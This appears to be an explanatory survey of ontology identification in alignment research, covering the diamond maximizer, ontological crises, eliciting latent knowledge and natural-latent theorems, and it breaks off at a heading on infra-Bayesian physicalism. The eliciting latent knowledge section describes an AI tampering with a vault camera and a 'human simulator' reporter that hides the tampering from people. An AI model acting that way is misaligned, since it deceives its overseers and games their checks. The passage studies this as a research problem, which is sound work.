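# Ontology identification in three alignment agendas: natural abstraction, infra-Bayesian physicalism and developmental interpretability

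## What ontology identification is and why it arises

An ontology, as computer scientists use the word, is the set of concepts or variables in which an agent or a model represents the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in one system's ontology corresponds to a concept or goal stated in another ontology, usually a human one. The problem arises in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want. People state what they want in words such as "diamond" or "person", but a machine that learns from data builds its own variables, and training doesn't guarantee that these match the words.

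### The diamond maximizer

The usual illustration of ontology identification is a machine with a very simple goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a wiki started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the task of writing a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and the score is the number of such atoms, so nobody has to explain happiness or justice to the machine. The exercise also assumes unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the world it acts on, and no rival machine of the same kind. Even with these simplifications, the program must still find diamond in its own model of the world.

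Programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may themselves be made of something unknown. Even if the programmers do know what diamond is, they may not know where it appears in the program's model.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, can't be given a goal such as maximizing diamonds unless we know how its models represent diamonds. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its sensor readings, and it relies most on those that have predicted well so far. We know the meaning only of the programs' outputs, which are predictions of, say, the bits a webcam sends. One of the programs might contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents. Telling the agent to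 maximize pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could satisfy that goal by seizing the webcam and showing it pictures.

Suppose the programmers fix the format of the model in advance. They know atomic physics as it stood around 1900, and they allow the agent only hypotheses in which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms. Each hypothesis lists every atom with its type number, which is 6 for carbon, and the atoms bonded to it. The goal now takes a few lines of code that count the entries of type 6 bonded to exactly four other entries of type 6. Since every hypothesis has the same format, the agent can run this count on any future it considers, weight each result by the probability of the hypothesis, and choose the action with the highest expected count.

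The agent then receives experimental data from the real universe, which has nuclei and quantum fields. None of its hypotheses contains either as a basic ingredient, so it can only search for the simplest arrangement of atoms that would produce the data. According to Arbital's analysis, that arrangement is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. This hypothesis looks silly from outside, but it is the best explanation the agent can consider.

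The agent now counts diamonds in the wrong universe. Its model represents the carbon in a real jeweller's window only as a state of the imaginary computer, so that carbon adds nothing to the total, and the agent chooses actions for their effect on the imaginary universe around the computer. It is hard to say what the agent would do. Arbital points out that an agent assigning zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one whose utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) gives all those universes the same score. By restricting the hypotheses, the programmers have in effect built an agent that is indifferent to the real world.

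A sensible person in the agent's position would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. The step isn't purely technical, because after learning about neutrons the agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The answer matters little for diamonds, but Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, where the concept carries moral weight and the facts about brains don't determine its boundary. Asking the programmers about doubtful cases would help, but if the agent's goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, it can no longer find them either.

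Defining the goal in terms of quantum fields would not remove the difficulty. Physicists have known about them for less than a century, and the difficulty can arise without new physics. A practical machine would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found a new particle. After any such change, a hand-coded goal may no longer refer to anything in the machine's model.

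A commenter on the Arbital page raises a more serious objection, that the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argues that nobody would hard-code a model of the world and attach nouns to it. A machine would learn what "programmer" means from experience, and could relearn it the same way under a new physics. This seems right about hard-coding, since a modern neural network contains no line of code about type-6 objects. But it leaves open whether the concept the machine learns from examples is the one people had in mind, especially in cases unlike the examples. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but finds the diamond maximizer a strange way to describe it.

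### Three versions of the problem

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argued that "ontology identification" covers several problems of very different difficulty. Pärnpuu sorted them by whether the model becomes more detailed, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory, or the detail stays the same while the context shifts, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. For the later research agendas, it is more useful to sort the problems by task: preserving a goal, reading what a system has worked out, or translating between agents.

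Pärnpuu attributes the first definition, which concerns preserving a goal, to Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, its understanding improves but its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe the same situation with a machine that values paperclips but models the universe better in terms of quantum fields. One solution is to define the goal over sensor readings, whose format never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the state of the region, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent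 may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc's own proposal is to map the new model back to the old one. The utility function U is defined on the states of the old model, and a function φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and applying U. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state, taking an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the action directly, and both models should predict nearly the same sensor readings. A program adjusts the two maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

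He tried this on a corridor. The agent's first model has four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end in the old model, and each location next to an end with its counterpart. It split the new middle location almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two inner locations of the old model. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other location 0, as one would hope.

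Arbital's statement that nobody has any candidate formula is a little unfair to de Blanc, who had one for small finite models, though he called the method ad hoc and said that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. His example also makes the problem easier, because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so matching the sensor readings is enough to determine where the goal belongs. Diamond in an unknown model of the universe has no sensor reading of its own to match.

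Reading what a trained system has worked out is a different task, which need not involve carrying over a goal. People want a true answer to a question in their own words. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), also uses a diamond, this time locked in a building called the SmartVault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using a predictor, a trained model that predicts the video the camera will record, given the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because somebody has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video.

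To get at that knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues show why this hope may fail. One reporter that fits the training data is a direct translator. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each position in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and answers in the person's terms. Another reporter that fits is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. In simple cases that person would be right, so the two reporters give the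 same answers and have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and then the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Two obvious remedies can fail. Penalizing complicated reporters stops discouraging the human simulator once the predictor's model is large enough. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, but the length of that model is fixed, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's model grows. Tampering with the vault deliberately and labeling the result from inside knowledge would not rule out a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. That reporter would pass the test but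 still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands. These are worst-case arguments about what training might produce, and Christiano and colleagues say they do not know which reporter it would find.

They also use the term ontology identification more narrowly than most people, for the special case in which the predictor reasons with a single probabilistic model and the only difficulty is matching its parts with human ones. In 2021 they could not say whether that case made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. They thought a mismatch over fundamental physics, which is the diamond maximizer's whole problem, was a helpful illustration but unlikely to happen. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal variables resemble nothing that a person would recognise as a concept.

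Translation between two agents is the most general of the three tasks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who study the same environment and come to make the same predictions about it using different internal concepts. They ask when Alice can be certain that her concepts are a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's are. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system, or the two might be scientific theories, such as Newtonian gravity and general relativity. In that example, physicists can recover the Newtonian concepts as a limit of general relativity.

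Solving one of these tasks does not solve the others. A proof that Alice's concepts are a function of Bob's shows that a direct translator exists, but training could still produce the human simulator. A truthful reporter lets people find out where the diamond is, but it does not affect what the vault's AI system will pursue after its model changes.

### Why the same predictions leave the matter open

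A model can predict well without containing the right concepts, as the example of a coin shows. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and each flip comes up heads with a probability equal to the bias. The bias is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly but it explains the flips people do observe. After three heads in four flips, this model gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip is heads.

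A second model uses an urn that starts with one black and one white ball. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and black counts as heads. After three black balls in four draws, the urn holds four black balls out of six, so the probability of black is again 2/3. The two models give every possible sequence of flips the same probability, so no amount of data from the coin can distinguish them. But the urn model contains only counts of balls, not a bias. A goal such as "find me a coin with a bias above 0.9" has a plain meaning in the first model but none in the urn model until somebody supplies a translation. In this case a translation exists, since the share of black balls settles down after very many draws and can then be treated as the bias, but a person has to work that out because the predictions alone don't show it.

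Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know at all. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". She writes down "rabbit", and this translation fits every later test. But a colleague's translation, "undetached rabbit-part", fits the same tests, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one. She might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, the colleague can answer that the native words for "is the same as" really mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Quine's defenders reply that some rival translation,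 however odd, will always fit the results.

Quine held two theses, and the weaker one is relevant to the coin. It is the underdetermination of theory by evidence, meaning that several theories fit all possible evidence. The stronger thesis, indeterminacy of translation, is that there is no fact about which translation is correct, even for someone who knows every physical fact. Noam Chomsky objected that translation is underdetermined only in the ordinary way, which leads nobody to doubt that there are facts about tables and trees. Wentworth and Lorell use "indeterminacy" for models that make the same predictions but have different internals. This is closer to underdetermination and does not require Quine's stronger thesis.

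Someone who studies an AI system has more evidence than Quine's translator, who could observe only when a speaker agreed or disagreed. They can also inspect the inside of a neural network. This access helps, but it does not solve the problem, since the reporter in the SmartVault also has access to the predictor's internal computation and may still turn out to be a human simulator. Quine never denied, however, that people translate successfully in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every logically possible meaning, so something must narrow the range.

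To say how far a translation succeeds, we need conditional entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and the result of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy of Y given X, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. It equals −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x), where the sum runs over all pairs of values.

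If Y is whether a fair die lands on an odd or even number, the conditional entropy of Y is zero for somebody who has seen the number, because the number determines Y. For somebody who knows only whether the number was above three, it is about 0.92 bits, slightly less than the one bit for somebody who knows nothing about the roll. If Y is instead one agent's concept and X is another's, H(Y|X) = 0 means that X determines Y, so an exact translation from X to Y exists. A small value means that X nearly determines Y, which is how Wentworth and Lorell allow for approximate translations.

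### Three research agendas

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. Their September 2025 paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concept is a function of another's. They call concepts that meet these conditions natural latents.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of agents that are part of the physical universe they reason about (Kosoy, interviewed on the AXRP podcast, episode 14, 2022). It defines goals over the computations that the universe carries out, so a goal need not refer to any particular model of physics.

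Developmental interpretability studies the internal structure of neural networks by examining how that structure forms during training. The research organisation Timaeus and the mathematician Daniel Murfet have pursued it since 2023. Its mathematical basis is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of learning in models where many different parameter settings produce the same function.

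## Natural abstraction: concepts that any good model must contain

Something must narrow the meanings that a child considers for a new word, and John Wentworth's explanation is that the world itself favours some concepts over others. He calls the general claim the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes it as the claim that certain low-dimensional summaries of the world are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. The essay disputes the hypothesis on the ground that abstractions depend on the observer.

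Wentworth breaks the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. The second is that the concepts people use in everyday thought and language are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

One of his examples is a turning gear. Each atom in the gear jitters, but collisions scramble the jitter so quickly that it has no predictable effect a metre away. The speed of rotation does affect machinery across the room, and anyone can work it out from any small patch of the gear by averaging the atoms' velocities and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle. A person or neural network with limited memory should therefore keep track of the rotation and ignore the jitter.

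This still leaves room for different concepts. One mind might track the gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks a single number that mixes the two. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition that would guarantee a translation whatever concepts the other mind uses.

### When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

Alice and Bob, the two agents with the same predictions but different concepts, each observe two parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a room or two batches of coin flips. Alice explains the values of X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ, and Bob explains them with a latent variable B. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ is a function of B, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

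Both latents have to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Formally, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ), so someone who knows the latent can't predict X₂ any better by looking at X₁. For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips. If you already know that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a run of heads in one batch doesn't help you predict the other. When mediation holds only approximately, the error is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the average number of bits that someone who knows Λ would still learn about X₂ from seeing X₁.

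Redundancy is the condition that each part alone reveals the latent. In the exact case, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate case, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε for some small ε. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any one patch shows the colour.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two regions that are not too close together. Redundancy holds because each region has so many molecules that either X₁ or X₂ alone gives the temperature almost exactly. Mediation holds because chaotic motion has scrambled the details, so once the temperature is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

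Some variables satisfy only one of the two conditions. "Whether the gas is above 20 degrees" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because someone who knows only that can still learn about one region's temperature by measuring the other. The temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll mediates but isn't redundant, because the die roll can't be determined from either region.

The central theorem is that if B mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ is redundant over them, then B determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call this "mediator determines redund", where a redund is any latent that satisfies the redundancy condition.

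The exact case has a short proof. Given any particular value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given that value of B. Only a constant can be independent of itself, because knowing the value of a variable that varies tells you something new about it. So Λ has only one possible value for each value of B, which makes it a function of B.

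For the approximate case it helps to put the theorem in terms of entropy and mutual information, as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* does. Start with H(Λ|B), the uncertainty about Λ for someone who knows B. Learning X₁ as well would leave at most H(Λ|X₁), so the rest of the uncertainty is information about Λ that X₁ supplies and B does not. That information can't exceed what X₁ reveals about X₂ beyond B, plus whatever X₂ leaves open about Λ. Adding up,

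H(Λ|B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂).

If the mediation error is ε_med and the redundancy error for each part is ε_red, the translation error is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, so small violations of the conditions cause at most a small translation error.

Wentworth and Lorell use this to show that Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ is a natural latent. The "if" half follows directly from the theorem, which applies whatever B is because Bob's latent mediates by assumption and a natural latent is redundant.

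For the "only if" half, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. It covers every latent Bob is allowed to use, including X₁ itself, which is allowed because someone who already knows X₁ can't predict X₂ any better by looking at X₁ again. So Λ must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too. Λ therefore satisfies the redundancy condition as well as mediation, which was already required. A weaker condition might be enough if Alice knew more about Bob, for instance that his memory is small, but without such knowledge no weaker condition is enough.

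A natural latent is therefore also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redund, since it determines every other redund. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so translation works in both directions. If only Alice does, Bob's latent may contain much that has no counterpart in hers.

### Two examples with coins

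A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Someone draws one at random and flips it in two batches of 11. Alice's latent Λ is which coin was drawn, so before the flips her uncertainty about Λ is one bit. Mediation holds exactly, since the flips are independent for anyone who knows the coin.

We can check redundancy by guessing that the coin favors whichever side came up more often in one batch. The guess is wrong if the 20% coin gives six or more heads, or the 80% coin gives five or fewer. Each has a probability of about 1.2%. A 1.2% chance of error on a yes-or-no question leaves about 0.092 bits of uncertainty, so H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are at most 0.092 bits. The true figure is lower, about 0.051 bits, because the guess ignores the exact count, and ten heads are much stronger evidence for the 80% coin than six.

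With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.051, the theorem gives H(Λ|B) ≤ 0.10 bits. Any latent Bob uses to explain the connection between the batches therefore contains at least 0.9 of the one bit that Alice cares about.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with more flips, in which the bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which here is the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is close to one half, since their median could easily be either side. For someone who knows the bias, the uncertainty about the first median is therefore at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell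 leave it as an exercise to show that this bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits, which follows from the inequality above because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

Bob can use the urn model of the same coin, which has counts of balls but no variable for the bias. His latent is then the contents of the urn after the first batch. This latent mediates because the next draws depend on the earlier ones only through those contents. So the theorem applies, and the translation it guarantees is easy to find: "heads came up more often" becomes "there are more black balls than white".

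Carol's median is a redund but not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "more heads than tails" doesn't capture that similarity. Alice could round the bias more finely, to the nearest tenth or hundredth, to explain more of what the batches share. But the two batches would then more often fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. The coin from the bag avoids this trade-off because only two biases are possible and they are far apart.

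### What the guarantee depends on

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂. Assuming they agree about everything would be strange if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system that predicts better than any person. Under the narrower assumption, the AI may forecast next month's weather far better than Alice does and still agree with her about two regions of a gas.

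The "if" half of the proof doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree. It uses only Bob's probabilities, so it's enough that, by Bob's better-informed estimate, the two parts still reveal the same value of Alice's concept, even if he knows of many other connections between them. The guarantee fails if better knowledge shows that the parts reveal different things. Suppose doctors recognise a disease by either a rash or a blood test, and an AI discovers that there are two diseases, one that causes the rash and one that affects the blood. The doctors' concept is then no longer redundant in the AI's model, and the doctors have to decide what they meant.

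The agents must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell state this as an assumption. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had made it one of their main objections in a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The side is then no longer redundant, because the centre of mass reveals it but the distance doesn't.

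Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because causes act locally. He sees no sense in using a variable that mixes the states of several distant patches of space, and he argues that how each patch is described doesn't affect the result. One reviewer answered that the centre of mass is a perfectly reasonable variable, which physicists use all the time. Wentworth's argument seems good enough for gases and gears, but it's harder to apply to a concept like "promise", which has no obvious pair of locations to examine.

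Even when the agents agree on X₁ and X₂, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists if and only if the two parts are independent given the value of some quantity that each of them determines. For example, two coins that each land heads half the time and match 75% of the time share about 0.19 bits of information. A latent that never varies leaves all of that shared information unexplained, while a latent that copies one coin leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty for someone who sees only the other. Neither is a good natural latent, so Alice has nothing she can be sure Bob shares.

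A reader of the 2023 review raised a different kind of awkward case, the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but no single one of them reveals the number. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that every concept is a natural latent. They advise agents who want to communicate to look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and to use words for those. This seems sensible for communication, but it is less suited to alignment, where people can't choose to care only about what translates well.

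### Tiny mixtures

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the predictions agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post, covers what happens when the predictions agree only approximately.

Two agents can make nearly the same predictions even though one has a natural latent that the other lacks. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of ten million bits each. Alice believes that both are random and unrelated, so in her model they have nothing in common and a constant latent is a perfect natural latent. Bob agrees with her except that he gives a probability of one in a million to the strings being exact copies of each other. If Alice is right, each new pair provides less than two millionths of a bit of evidence against Bob's model, so it would take an enormous amount of data to tell the two agents apart.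 But Bob has a natural latent, with no counterpart in Alice's model, that records whether the strings are copies and, if so, of what. It satisfies both conditions almost perfectly and contains about ten bits of information on average, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of containing ten million bits.

In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. The doubt is fair, since the construction relies on a rare event that involves a vast amount of shared detail. If a concept has only two values, a one-in-a-million exception adds little more than 0.00002 bits to the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell also have a theorem for an agent that averages several models with adjustable weights. If a latent stays natural however the weights change, it is approximately natural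 in each model. Alice's constant latent would fail that condition, because it stops being natural as soon as the possibility of copies gets more weight.

But all the errors are averages, and an average can be small even when a rare case goes completely wrong. An AI system that acts on the world can make a rare case common. A bound of 0.12 bits under ordinary conditions gives little assurance if the system is looking for unusual situations, as the AI in the SmartVault does when it searches for actions that produce good-looking video.

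### A function that nobody may be able to find

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it gives no method for finding that function in a neural network. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated this gap with one-way permutations, which are scrambling functions that a computer can easily apply but can't in practice undo. Scrambling a message this way preserves all its information, so the conditional entropy of the message given the scrambled version is zero, but nobody could read it. If a network stored human concepts in this form, they would satisfy the theorem, but nobody could use them.

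The "only if" half of the proof shows that the guarantee can be very weak. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, so an agent that just memorises raw data counts as having all of Alice's natural latents. In that case "Alice's concept is a function of Bob's" means only that the concept can be computed from the data, which Alice already knew. Researchers would like the network to contain a separate variable for the concept, and Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for expecting this. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. A system that has to cope with losing individual inputs should also tend to keep track of it, because the information is available from several places. These expectations about training are reasonable, but the theorems don't establish them, so researchers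 have to test them on real networks.

Wentworth agreed with the criticism about encoding and wrote in 2023 that the problem had been his main work for the previous month. The 2025 theorems still concern only amounts of information. They also leave out learning, such as how many examples or how much computation a system would need to arrive at a given latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which natural latent each word stands for and where in the world it applies.

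Later work has done more to address other complaints in the 2023 review. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems of the time held only in infinite limits. One theorem described the information that survives at an infinite distance, whereas the rotation of a gear matters a few metres away and not at all in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too. He and Lorell later presented natural latents as a framework that handles approximation, which led to the bounds in bits, such as those for the coins. The reviewers also found that several arguments were only sketches and that Wentworth had claimed more than he had proved. He conceded that he had been overexcited in one place. The 2025 paper has full proofs, though of narrower claims. It does not prove that most systems in our universe have small summaries, which was part of the original hypothesis.

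The reviewers worried most about the lack of experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major test. He answered that he had run simple checks on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case. Other researchers have since measured how far networks converge on the same representations, but the natural latents agenda has stayed small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of one to ten full-time workers.

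### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition of redundancy than the one in the theorems above. Under the looser definition, each part alone must give nearly as much information about the latent as both parts together, but neither has to determine its value. They call a latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation a stochastic natural latent. If each part does determine the latent, it is a deterministic natural latent. Until August 2026, nobody knew how much the stricter definition excludes.

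A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gave an everyday example. Suppose your mirror fogs up at exactly the temperatures at which you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror, and if you know whether the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you can't work out the exact temperature from the mirror, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. A related variable, whether the temperature is on the foggy side of the threshold, is a deterministic natural latent.

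The looser definition gives a weaker guarantee. Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to a natural latent, and the combination would still be a stochastic natural latent, but no latent of Bob's would determine her coin toss. However, stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, since one only needs three variables such that each mediates between the other two. It would be convenient if a stochastic natural latent always implied a deterministic one of similar quality. In the exact case this is easy to prove, because one can throw away the noise. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for a proof of the approximate case.

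In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random using only one of the two observables, so that one redundancy condition held exactly. They then looked for latents that could not be improved on one condition without getting worse on another, and argued that these had the structure of the exact case. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that an intermediate step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. The theorems on translation were unaffected because they assume deterministic redundancy.

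*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* made partial progress in January 2026. Any pair of observables has at least three deterministic latents, which are a constant and a copy of each observable. The lowest error among these three is an upper bound on the error of the best deterministic latent, as in the example of the two coins that match 75% of the time.

Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, published on 11 August 2026, finally gave a proof. Lorell spent about a month working with large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any distribution over two finite observables, and any latent Λ, there is a latent Γ that is a function of the observables and satisfies

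I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)].

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket on the right is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C is 1771.

A constant of that size is too large for most purposes. If the stochastic errors add up to a thousandth of a bit, the deterministic errors might still add up to 1.77 bits, which is more than the one bit a yes-or-no concept can hold. The withdrawn proof had given a constant of 9. In the discussion of *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, readers announced improvements to 698 and then to 96, and another reader reported a proof that C can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. With a constant of 2, the deterministic errors in this example would add up to at most two thousandths of a bit,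 and the distinction between the two definitions would hardly matter.

Lorell admits that the proof is unfit for human reading and that he hasn't checked its internals carefully. Lean rules out mistakes in the steps, so the main remaining risk is that the statement it checked isn't the one people intended. One reader had already formalized the conjecture in Lean without using AI, and reported that the new proof also settles that version. Another reader hoped for a stronger result, in which Γ would have to mediate at least as well as Λ while its redundancy errors stayed within a fixed multiple. That result is false because a stochastic latent can copy X₁ rarely and otherwise stay blank, which improves mediation slightly while adding very little redundancy error, and a deterministic latent can't copy X₁ only some of the time.

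### Human values as functions of latents

Natural latents matter for alignment because people mostly care about things they don't observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that few people think about. He would much prefer the world without it, but unless the AI already considers the difference important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it in the snapshots and will rank the two worlds about the same. His values are therefore a function of latent variables in his own model of the world, such as whether people far away are being killed, rather than of what he sees.

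*The Pointers Problem* defines ontology identification precisely as the problem of finding which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to the latents in a person's model. Some latents may correspond to nothing. Somebody may care about pleasing the spirits of her ancestors, for example, and an accurate model of the world may contain nothing that fits that description. People also care about things they have never tried to estimate. A man who wants strangers to be well doesn't track how each one is doing, so an AI can't copy an estimate of their wellbeing from him.

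If the latents that people care about are natural latents and the theorem's assumptions hold, an AI's model is guaranteed to contain the information. Diamond looks like a promising case. A chip from either end of a stone reveals the crystal structure, and for someone who knows the structure and the temperature, the jiggling of the atoms at one end doesn't help predict the jiggling at the other. An AI that models how the two ends are connected has to represent the structure somehow, even if its physics has no basic entity called carbon. But the conditions for a natural latent are averages over ordinary stones, so they don't settle whether a stone made of carbon-14 would count as diamond.

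Pain is a harder case. A person's face and nerve activity often reveal the same thing, but a stoic's face reveals little, so the redundancy error may be large in just the cases where it matters that somebody notices. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought we would be especially fortunate if human values as a whole turned out to be natural abstractions, since even crude alignment methods might then work. A more modest hope is that AI systems will at least have simple representations of many of the concepts people use to describe what they value. This would make it easier to read the information a system holds, even if nobody can identify a variable for "good". Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how many human concepts an AI will share.

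## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: goals defined over computations

Natural latents make translation possible when the concepts people care about have the right form. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel look for a kind of goal that needs no new translation when an agent's theory of physics changes. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which they published in late 2021, an agent's goal refers to what computer programs output and which of them the universe runs.

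### Bridge rules

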